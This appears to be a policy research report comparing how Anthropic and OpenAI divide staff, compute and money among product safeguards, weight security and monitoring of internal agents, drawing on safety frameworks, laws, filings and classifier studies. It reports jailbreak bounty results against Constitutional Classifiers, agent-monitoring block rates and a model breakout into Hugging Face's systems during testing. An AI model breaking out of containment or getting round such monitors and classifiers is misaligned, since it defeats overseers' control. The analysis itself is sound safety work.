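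In October 2024, Anthropic published non-binding plans for both halves of ASL-3. The product half had four layers: access rules for different customers, classifiers that block text as the model writes it, slower monitoring afterwards, and a procedure for detecting and patching new jailbreaks. The security half had 17 items. Among other things, staff would get only temporary access to model weights, with another employee's approval, company computers would run only approved software, and fake weights would serve as bait for intruders. Anthropic appears to have given security serious thought, though the number of items is a poor measure of effort.

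Neither the product safeguards nor the security requirements were equally strict in every case. Anthropic's 2024 policy required public products to withstand intensive red-teaming (attacks by testers), but for internal use it required access controls and monitoring instead. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders that ASL-3 security had to stop.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy now lists Anthropic's own plans separately from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow those recommendations if other developers don't.

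Anthropic's recommendations for the industry differ most from its own plans on weight security. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to design a new biological weapon, it recommends that the industry adopt security roughly in line with SL4. For itself, it plans protection at least as strong as ASL-3, extended to more kinds of use. For automated AI research, it again recommends SL4 for the industry, along with internal controls strong enough to stop even a company's chief executive from getting around its usage policy. Anthropic itself plans ambitious security research projects, comprehensive logging of AI development, alignment tests, better red-teaming of its product safeguards and public reports.

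Anthropic still promises that if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

Reactions to the rewrite were mixed. The research centre GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, thought honesty about constraints was better than commitments a company wouldn't keep, but worried that other labs would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objecting that Anthropic promises a good argument and then decides what counts as one. His objection matters most for the internal safeguards, because outsiders can't test Anthropic's argument about them.

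### What Anthropic must report about internal models

The rewrite also added a requirement to report on some unreleased models. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must cover an internal model if Anthropic determines that the model's risks from misalignment or automated research could significantly exceed those already reported. At a minimum, this includes any model Anthropic is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic determines between reports that it is using such a model, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

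Under this rule, the public could learn about a model before its launch if the model spends as long inside the company as Claude Mythos Preview did. But the 30 days start only when Anthropic makes the determination. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the review before internal deployment, the monitoring of internal use, and sandboxes (closed-off environments that limit what a model can reach).

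Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of its safety targets, includes a plan to audit the alignment of risky internal models. Under that plan, the executive in charge of the policy "can (and usually will)" let staff use a model temporarily before its audit is complete. By contrast, Anthropic planned to audit a significantly more capable public model before release.

Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report in only two cases. The first is when its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, requests one, though that review can be private. The second is when the report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research and Anthropic has redacted so much that readers can't judge the report's conclusions. Anthropic counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive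 cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to increase further.

Events in November 2026 showed how hard this is to apply. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models in mid-July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that five days later, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the automated research threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Yet in an assessment dated the day before the filing, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not met it. Zinner points out that both can be true. But unless the trust asks for an outside review, Anthropic must get one only if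 a particular model crosses the threshold, so the filing alone may not trigger that duty.

For METR's review, Anthropic provided a private version of the report and other non-public data. Anthropic could redact non-public information from METR's text, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

The 2026 policy also requires Anthropic to maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for security, product safeguards, alignment and policy, most of them with target dates. Anthropic publicly grades its progress on these goals, though they aren't hard commitments. The policy says that safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities", and that public goals help the company give that work enough resources.

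The log of changes is the most useful part for the question of crowding out, because it records some of Anthropic's decisions about resources. One internal security goal was to build a small mock-up of a research environment under extreme security, to learn how much such security would slow people down. In May 2026, Anthropic moved the deadline for the first phase from May 15 to September 30, after deciding to focus the resources on another security goal, a long list of improvements across the company. By October it had prototypes of isolated environments and an inventory of the controls it would need, but it had not focused on the matching physical security, "in favor of other work".

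Anthropic did better on a product goal, which it met in October, almost three months early. The goal was to have an automated system that could find jailbreaks in its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons at least as well as the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. In a comparison on biological weapons, the system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 combinations of test question and classifier version.

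In the May delay, the resources went to different security work, so products didn't crowd out security. The October entry is less clear because Anthropic didn't specify the other work. One product goal finished early, and one security goal lost its physical component. This fits the theory that labs favour what outsiders can test, but two goals are too few to establish a pattern.

Of the five goals remaining on Anthropic's list in October, one concerns products (automating investigations of customers who misuse the models), two concern policy proposals, and two are mainly internal. By January 2027, Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development activities and to use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It aims to complete the security improvements by July 2027. The list has had no alignment goal since Anthropic retired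 the last one in October. Anthropic has also stopped routinely checking samples of its training data against its published principles for Claude, because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed.

### OpenAI's rule for models at the Critical level

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines two capability levels, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, for example by helping a novice create a known biological threat. A Critical model creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, for example by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new pathogen. The framework requires OpenAI to put robust safeguards on a High model before deploying it and to apply security controls while developing it. Under Section 4.4, a Critical model needs safeguards during development whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

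An unreleased model just below Critical must therefore be hard to steal, but section 4.4 doesn't require OpenAI to contain it. Such a model could still be good enough at hacking to break into another company. The framework does apply to important agents that OpenAI deploys only internally, if they substantially advance the state of the art. But a model in training or under test isn't necessarily deployed, and testing is when OpenAI is most likely to remove the refusals. The rule also depends on a rating, and OpenAI may have to run a model for some time before it can rate it. Finally, the framework tracks ability in biology and chemistry, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, so a model that pursues its tasks recklessly doesn't trigger section 4.4 unless it has Critical ability in one of these areas.

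The July 2026 breakout into Hugging Face's systems seems to have happened in this gap, since OpenAI was testing the models at the time. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* discussed that incident separately from preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. This suggests that OpenAI probably hadn't rated the models in the July test as Critical.

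OpenAI has since moved towards rules that depend less on the rating. It was rewriting the framework by mid-August, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. This requirement would cover models long before release and at any capability level. But OpenAI presented its guidelines as initial and was still working on a framework to codify them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes sandboxes for models in research, alignment tests and close monitoring for models deployed internally, and protection against both misuse and misalignment for released products.

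### California's SB 53

Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing power. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased model weights from insiders and outsiders, and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also explain how the company reviews its safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company.

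SB 53 also requires these companies to send California's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of internal risk every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. This gives officials some information about internal deployment that the public doesn't get.

SB 53 covers internal safeguards at least as much as product safeguards, but it sets no minimum standard for either. A company complies if it describes modest security and then provides it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is tiny for companies of this size. A developer has to report a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or injury, so a spy agency could copy a model without triggering that duty.

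In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53 and other regulations, and kept its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. The compliance framework covers cyberattacks, for which the voluntary policy has no threshold, as well as sabotage by AI systems, weight protection and incident response. The timing, a month before SB 53 took effect, fits the prediction that labs publish policies when a law begins to cover internal controls, but it isn't evidence that the controls improved.

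### The European Union's code of practice

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a code of practice published in July 2025 gives companies a way to show that they comply. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Companies that sign the code must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. For security, they must state which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders. They must also protect the model's weights until they publish or delete them, including against attempts by the model to copy itself out. The code therefore requires a security target, whereas SB 53 requires only a description of the company's security practices. The code exempts a model from the security commitment if a more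 capable one is already available for anyone to download.

The AI Act can be read in two ways on whether these duties apply to a model that a company never places on the EU market. The narrow reading is that they don't, because the Act regulates providers that place models on the market and excludes research, testing and development before that point. Under this reading, a lab could use a powerful model internally for a year without having any obligations to the EU for that model.

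The broader reading relies on recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble. It excludes models used purely for internal processes, but only if those processes aren't essential to providing a product or service and don't affect people's rights. A model that writes much of the code for a lab's products might well be essential to them. The code of practice also applies its security commitment over a model's whole life, which supports covering the development period of any model that eventually goes on sale, but not a research model that is never sold. Kwon and Casper list this kind of ambiguity about scope as one of the main ways internal systems could escape regulation.

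### Bills in the US Congress

Federal law could close some of these gaps. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, written for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must address risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wants legislation to include embedded evaluators, who are independent testers with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily.

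Members of Congress had put forward three major AI proposals by December 4, 2026, but none had become law, according to the Transformer article *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act's main check would be a requirement that companies get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies, where they could examine internal safeguards directly, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

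## Staff, computing power and money

A company selling shares to the public in the United States has to publish its accounts. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), from October 26, therefore contains financial details that no safety framework provides. Anthropic added its third-quarter results a week later. The main figures are grouped by type of cost, such as pay and computing, so they show how much the company spends but very little about how it divides its safety effort among the three kinds of safeguard.

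### What the accounts show

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on September 30, 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). In the first half of 2026, it spent $3.15 billion on personnel and $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports an operating loss of $693 million on revenue of $16.3 billion for those six months, which implies operating costs of about $17 billion. Compute and infrastructure therefore made up about 53% of costs and personnel about 19%.

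These figures don't show any of the three kinds of safeguard separately. The personnel total includes both security engineers and salespeople, and the compute total includes both the chips that run classifiers and those that train the next model.

The reported figures for OpenAI also don't show how much of its computing power was used to train models, answer customers or monitor for misuse. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, summarises press reports of OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which show costs of $34 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion. About half of the costs were payments to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing power and one of its investors.

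Even a separate budget line for security would be hard to interpret. Anthropic's personnel costs rose by about $2.6 billion from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, and $1.9 billion of that was stock compensation. The recorded cost of stock grants generally rises with a company's valuation, so a security budget could double without the team adding any staff.

Anthropic doesn't seem to be short of money, so if its security is weaker than it should be, a lack of cash is probably not the reason. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Outside shareholders would also struggle to force cuts to safety spending, since the founders' special class of stock will carry 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, perhaps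 to make the company sound more normal.

### How many people work on security

Anthropic's safety framework used to include a forecast that meeting its ASL-3 Security Standard would take roughly 5–10% of the company's employees, working on security and related tasks. The forecast appeared in the second version of the framework, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. It was never a commitment, so Anthropic wouldn't be breaking a promise if it employed fewer security staff today.

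Five to ten percent of employees would have been 47 to 94 people at the end of 2024 and 265 to 530 in September 2026. Security needs don't necessarily grow in proportion to headcount, because a data centre needs about the same number of guards whether the company has 1,000 employees or 5,000. But each new employee is another person whom a spy could recruit or trick, and the models have become much more valuable to steal.

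Safety's share of a lab's resources also depends on whether it is measured against staff or spending. At average pay, 5–10% of employees would have cost Anthropic about $160–315 million in the first half of 2026, or 1–2% of its operating costs. If the true figure were in the middle of both ranges, a critic could round down and describe the team as 1% of spending, while a defender could round up and describe it as 10% of staff.

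Anthropic doesn't appear to publish how many people work on security, product safeguards or alignment (making models pursue the goals their developers intend). The best-known outside estimate is from the Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026), who wrote in March in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on "a single transatlantic flight". She based this on what she called a rough estimate of how the companies are staffed. She also compared the investment in safety roles to a rounding error next to the money for making the systems more powerful.

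If Anthropic's headcount grew at a steady rate, it had about 3,100 employees in March, and its old benchmark would imply 155 to 310 security staff. They alone would have filled at least half of Olson's plane, since a large airliner carries about 300 people. Either her estimate leaves out most security staff, or Anthropic had far fewer of them than it once expected to need. The first seems more likely, because people usually use "safety" for research on models and policies for their use, and "security" for the protection of computer systems. If so, her estimate is little help in comparing product safeguards with weight security, because it covers only one of them.

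Job adverts also give some indication of where labs direct their safety effort. Digital Watch's *AI safety push sees Anthropic and OpenAI recruit explosives specialists* reported that in March 2026 Anthropic was looking for a policy specialist to design and monitor the rules for how its models respond to questions about chemical weapons and explosives. The role included responding to signs of escalation in real time. OpenAI was hiring researchers and a threat modeller for its Preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks from its models.

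The Anthropic job clearly belongs to product safeguards. The OpenAI jobs are harder to place, because a team that finds a dangerous capability in a model can use the result to justify stronger refusals, stronger weight security or both. Neither advert includes the number of people already doing this work. News coverage of hiring is also a biased sample, because reporters are more likely to write about an AI company seeking an explosives expert than one seeking a security engineer, a routine hire for any large technology company. Someone who counted headlines would conclude that labs hire mainly for product safeguards even if they hired ten security engineers for every weapons specialist.

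### Where the computing power goes

Labs say more about computing power than about staff. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, by the economist Gan (2026), quotes a filing in which Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" for research, model development, customers and internal use. Demand has historically exceeded capacity, so one use could crowd out another.

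Anthropic can buy more chips, but at a higher price. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. About $5 billion of its third-quarter compute was under short-term commitments, which Rijo reports cost significantly more than comparable long-term ones. Chips are therefore like the case in the staffing example where each hire costs more than the last. A lab that expands its product classifiers would take some of the chips it needs from other uses and buy the rest.

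The table shows how Anthropic and OpenAI have divided their compute. All figures are from Gan except the last two, which are from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

| Company and period | Share | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About 75% of compute spending | Research and development |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 50% of compute spending | Research and development |
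| Anthropic, 2025 | About 60% of compute spending | Research and development, by an outside estimate |
| Anthropic, 2025 | At least 62% of compute spending | Everything except paying customers |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least 73% of compute spending | Everything except paying customers |
| Anthropic, July 13–20, 2026 | About 6% of research compute | Safety work |
| Anthropic, July 13–20, 2026 | About 12% of research compute | Research driven by AI |

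Gan calculated the 73% figure by subtraction. Anthropic's accounts imply that serving paying customers took at most 27% of its compute spending, so at least 73% went to everything else. That includes free users, Anthropic's own everyday use of its models and safety research, so the figure is not the share spent on making models more powerful. Product safeguards are probably split between the two shares, with classifiers for paying customers in the 27% and classifiers for free users in the 73%. Monitors for internal agents would also be in the 73%.

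The 6% figure is the closest thing to a published safety budget from any of the big labs. It comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026. In the first half of 2026, 73% of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs was about $6.5 billion. If all of that had gone to research, and if the week in July was typical, safety work would have used roughly $390 million of compute in six months. The true figure could be lower, because free users and internal use took some of the $6.5 billion. It couldn't be higher than about $540 million, which is 6% of all the compute Anthropic paid for.

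This is a small share compared with what some researchers want. Gan cites a call by Bengio and colleagues for labs to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. But compute is only part of a budget, and safety research usually needs much less of it than training a frontier model does. Anthropic made this point itself and warned that the compute share doesn't directly represent its total safety effort, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure. A team of 100 people studying a small model for signs of deception might use fewer chips than one engineer launching a large training run.

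In the same week, AI-driven research used about twice as much of Anthropic's research compute as safety work did. Internal containment has to control the agents doing this research, so the comparison gives some idea of how much activity there is to watch. The two categories may overlap, since an agent can do safety research.

Anthropic also published figures on how it monitors its agents. One system checks actions before the agents take them. In August 2026, it covered more than a billion agent decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000. A second system reviews transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further checks. The roughly 50 with the highest priority go to a human.

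One or two people could probably read 50 transcripts a week, so the monitoring takes very few reviewers. But building it may have taken many engineers, and the amount of compute it uses is unknown. A low headcount is therefore weak evidence of neglect. It is unclear whether reading 50 transcripts is enough. The automated filter might be good enough that the rest aren't worth reading, or 50 might be all the team can handle.

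### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, over the next four years. In May 2024, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team responsible, left the company, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had been struggling for compute and that safety had become a lower priority than products. Fortune reported that month, citing anonymous sources, that the team had never received the promised 20%.

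Even if OpenAI had kept its pledge in full, the share of its compute spent on alignment could have fallen. The pledge covered 20% of the compute that OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, and by You's estimate, the company's compute spending has been tripling every year. If its total compute grew at the same rate, 20% of the 2023 amount would be less than 1% of the total three years later.

Leike's complaint is direct testimony that products crowded out safety at a lab. However, he was describing competition between alignment research and new products. He didn't claim that refusals and classifiers, which are also safety work, took computing power from his team. The episode supports the view that a lab under commercial pressure will limit resources for safety research that customers can't see, but it doesn't show that those resources went to visible safeguards instead.

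### Who should give up the chips

If a lab wants to do more safety research, it has to take the compute from something else, and Gan's paper is mainly about where it should come from. In his model, a lab divides its chips among capability research, safety research and customers, starting with 50%, 5% and 45%. Safety research builds up knowledge, which reduces the risk of losing control of AI at every later date. Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, because a lab learns something just by studying the models it has released. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, s. Compared with the start, the speed of learning is:

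½ + ½√(s / 5%)

Raising the safety share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about 21%. Doubling the speed would take a share of 45%.

A lab can get chips for safety work by taking them from customer service, which leaves customers with less service, or from capability research, which slows that research. Slower research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new capability arrives. But the lab also spends longer at each dangerous level of capability, and customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that the research frees when it finishes.

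If customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received during an 18-month period of very fast AI progress, the safety share can rise from 5% to 14.8%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. If the lab also does more of the safety work early, the probability falls to 51%. Gan took the starting figure of 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents these results as consequences of that group's judgments, not as estimates. When he starts from 25% instead, early safety work lowers the probability to 14%.

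In the baseline case, customers should give up the chips if they could use all the compute freed when the research is finished. Capability research should give them up instead if it takes more than about 64% of compute, because a lab doing that much research can do slightly less without much delay. Anthropic's figure was 62% for 2025 and 73% for the first half of 2026. Both figures include free users and internal use, so Gan accepts that the true research share could be below 64% even in 2026.

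The model has no separate category for product safeguards or weight security, and loss of control is the only danger it includes. It is still useful here because it shows how much compute goes to other uses. A manager who wants more monitoring of internal agents could take chips from capability research, which probably uses at least half of the total, rather than from the classifiers that protect the product. Refusals would therefore take computing power away from containment mainly if the company set a fixed budget for all safety work and both had to draw on it. Neither lab has published such a budget, but it is a realistic possibility because companies often set budgets by department.

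### Why the counts are hard to compare

Many people at a lab work on more than one kind of safeguard, such as engineers whose monitors cover both customers and internal agents. Anyone counting staff has to assign these people to one team, count them twice or split their time. The choice could easily change which kind of safeguard appears to have the most staff.

"Safety" is also a broad term that can include research on whether a model is deceptive, moderation of violent or sexual content, support for users in distress, and policing of spam. A lab with 500 safety staff might have 400 of them working on ordinary misuse of its products. That work is worth doing, but it wouldn't protect the model weights or stop an agent from breaking out.

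Comparing only research compute would also underestimate the resources that go to product safeguards, because it leaves out the compute used to run classifiers for customers. Running a classifier on a customer's conversation is part of the cost of serving that customer, so it probably doesn't count as safety work in Anthropic's 6%, which covers only research and development. Paying customers used at most about $2.4 billion of Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2026, so each 1% that classifiers added to the cost of serving them would have been up to $24 million.

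A lab's safety share also depends on where it draws the line between safety research and capability research. Work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose definitions for use in limiting AI progress. They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than let a company relabel capability research as safety, and they accept that no definition will match what actually improves capabilities. A lab that wants to look responsible has an incentive to count more of its work as safety. Under Westover and Sheffield's definitions, Anthropic's safety share might come out lower than 6%, depending on how strict Anthropic was in its own estimate.

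Comparing companies is harder still. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, whose accounts also cover Search, YouTube and a large cloud business. Its models may benefit from data centres, guards and security teams that Google built for other reasons. Counting only the security staff inside Google DeepMind would understate how much protects its model weights, while counting all of Alphabet's would greatly overstate it. Meta and Microsoft have the same problem. Anthropic and OpenAI are easier to measure because AI is nearly all they do, but they rent most of their computing power, so the companies that own the data centres pay for part of their physical security.

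### What a three-way split would require

No lab appears to publish how it divides its staff, compute or money among product safeguards, weight security and internal agent containment. Anthropic's 6% figure covers one week and separates only safety from other research, using the company's own definitions.

According to the website Globaia, METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic in October 2026 was going to examine how the company divides compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part before METR reached any conclusions. The 6% is therefore still Anthropic's own estimate. The company plans to let its embedded evaluators monitor figures like this one, which would make later estimates more credible.

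Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how a lab could keep better records by logging each job on its chips, including the chip hours it used, who ran it, on which model and for what type of work. Their sample log has separate labels for research, customers' use, internal use and monitoring. A lab could get most of a three-way split from this log by also labelling whether each monitoring job watches customers or internal agents.

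Auditing the log would be the difficult part. Dean and Larsen think that extra checks could limit the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat. That is accurate enough to tell whether capability research takes 66% of compute or 20%, the two cases in their invented example. But if the error is six percentage points of total compute, it is at least as large as the whole share Anthropic uses for safety research, and an auditor couldn't tell whether a lab had doubled its safety work or stopped it.

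Even a perfect log of chip use would leave out nearly all the work of securing model weights, because guards, background checks, encryption and strict limits on who has access use almost no AI chips. A lab would have to report that work in staff and dollars.

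## Tests and costs of product safeguards

To test refusals, a lab can ask the model forbidden questions thousands of times and count the useful answers. It can also run the safeguard on ordinary conversations to count the harmless requests it blocks and measure the added computing cost. With these three numbers, a manager can easily compare this month's version with last month's. In the multitask model, people put more effort into work that is easy to measure in this way. But this work can still hurt the business. Stronger refusals in 2026 annoyed customers of both Anthropic and OpenAI, and OpenAI also delayed a launch to improve its safeguards.

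### How the layers work together

The classifiers on a product such as Fable 5 check the prompt first, then the answer while the model is writing it. When a classifier flags either one and a weaker model answers instead, Anthropic charges the weaker model's rate for that answer. If the classifiers miss something, the model may still refuse because of its training.

Deciding what to block is the hard part. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups. It tries to block all prohibited uses, such as ransomware. For now it also tries to block high-risk work that professionals do legitimately, such as breaking into a client's network to test it. It allows much low-risk work, such as listing the services a network exposes to the public, but blocks a large fraction as a safety margin. It doesn't intend to block benign work such as debugging, though it sometimes does.

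A lab often can't tell from a prompt whether its author is a criminal or a paid tester, so vetted access programmes check the customer instead. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes one programme for cyber defenders and another for life scientists. Members of each get models with looser safeguards in their own field. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company planned to give its Astra model's advanced cyber abilities first to a small group of testers, then to defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI also uses account checks to make Astra refuse a broader range of requests from accounts that look risky.

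To check past use, Anthropic needs records that many companies don't want a supplier to keep. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5's users had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and answers for 30 days. Anthropic then worked with more than 100 customers on a system that stores the records on the customer's own cloud servers.

### Two versions of Constitutional Classifiers

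Anthropic has published two unusually detailed studies of its classifiers. In one, *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a plain-English list of permitted and forbidden content. They used language models to generate training examples from this list for two classifiers, one for prompts and another that could cut off an answer partway through.

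The researchers then offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get past a prototype with a universal jailbreak, a technique that works on nearly every question in a field. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 active participants submitted 113 reports. No report included answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gave, but nine included such answers to more than six.

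The prototype refused nearly half of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic couldn't have sold it. Sharma and colleagues then trained a more selective version that covered only chemical weapons. The human attackers never tried that version, so its results come from automated tests. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built the successor, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026).

| Version | Human testing | Result against attacks | Refusals of ordinary traffic | Added computing cost |
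|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | About 4,700 hours | No universal jailbreak | About 44% | More than the selective version |
| 2025 selective version | None | Blocked 95% of automated attacks | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | 23.7% of the cost of running the model |
| 2026 successor | About 1,700 hours | One serious gap in 198,000 attempts | 0.05% | 3.5% of the previous system's added cost |

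Sharma and colleagues also replayed a sample of the attackers' prompts against different combinations of safeguards. Trained refusals alone did very little against these determined attackers, whose prompts succeeded about 14% of the time, compared with about 16% against a model with no safeguards. The 16% figure is probably low because the attackers had reworded their questions so much that the answers were less harmful. Adding a classifier for prompts cut the success rate to 2%, and adding one for answers cut it to 0.5%.

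For the successor, Cunningham and colleagues made the classifier judge each answer together with its prompt, which closed some gaps that testers had found in the older design. To save computing power, they added a first check that uses very little of it because it reuses calculations the model already makes while writing. This check sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier that uses more computing power.

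The successor's 3.5% is a share of the previous system's cost, not of the cost of running Claude. If the previous system cost about as much as the 2025 selective version, the successor adds less than 1% to the cost of running the model. On a computing bill of $2.4 billion, the upper limit for Anthropic's paying customers in the first half of 2026, the older classifiers would have added roughly $570 million and the successor about $20 million. These estimates are rough because the two studies tested classifiers on different models and Anthropic may not run the same classifiers on every product.

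The improvement in robustness is less certain. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as serious if it gets useful answers to more than five of eight weapons questions. Testers found 13 such attacks in 695,000 attempts on the previous system. At that rate, they would have found about four in 198,000 attempts on the successor, but they found one. If the two systems were equally robust and attempts were independent, testers would still find one or none about 12% of the time.

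The redesign also accounts for only a small part of the fall in refusals. Cunningham and colleagues compare the new system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but in their own tests the previous type of system refused only 0.073% of traffic.

Tests of safeguards can overstate or understate their weaknesses. In the 2025 trial, the highest-scoring attackers mostly exploited the marking scheme, and Sharma and colleagues thought the scores greatly overstated how useful many of the answers were. A bounty programme may also not attract the best attackers. Experts working outside it found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version of the 2026 system, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

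### What testers found in the Fable and Astra models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026. Its classifiers fired so consistently in cyber tests that Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) rates the model as no more useful for cyber tasks than Claude Opus 4.8, the weaker model that answers in its place.

Three outside companies attacked these safeguards. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. It reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed them and concluded that its policy allowed everything in one of them and the individual requests behind the other ten. In four of the sessions, the testers ended up with a working exploit, but Fable 5.1 had supplied only part of it. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker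 tried 200 harmful or borderline questions and got useful information on two, both borderline.

These are good results, although Anthropic decided what counted as a break. Anthropic also reports no evidence of a "critical" jailbreak, but critical is the highest of five levels on its draft severity scale, and a jailbreak that is powerful but hard to find could be rated lower.

Government testers have published less. According to Anthropic, researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Fable 5 before and after the June changes to its safeguards and agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic gave no figures with this assessment. CAISI and its British counterpart also tested versions of the Constitutional Classifiers.

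OpenAI has put more work into trained refusals. Before counting the classifiers, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Without the extra safeguards, the model behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. A lab with strong classifiers can probably tolerate weaker refusals in a product, but a version without classifiers lacks that protection.

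All these tests measure what an outside customer can get. Anthropic turned off the cyber safeguards to measure the same model's full abilities, and the model built working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts against an outdated version of Firefox that had known flaws and lacked some of its usual defences. The refusal scores don't measure who inside Anthropic can use the model without safeguards, or what it can reach when it runs. OpenAI believes its production safeguards, which were not switched on at the time, would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in.

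Good scores also don't show that product safeguards took effort away from other safety work. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Stein-Perlman argued that preventing misuse by customers is much easier than stopping thieves working for states or misaligned models, and that "we largely know how to do it". If he is right, a lab that divided its effort evenly would still make faster progress on product safeguards.

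### The cost of blocking harmless requests

Anthropic set Fable 5 to block almost all biology questions when it launched the model in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months while the company built a more precise classifier. Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, but biologists couldn't use the model for professional research.

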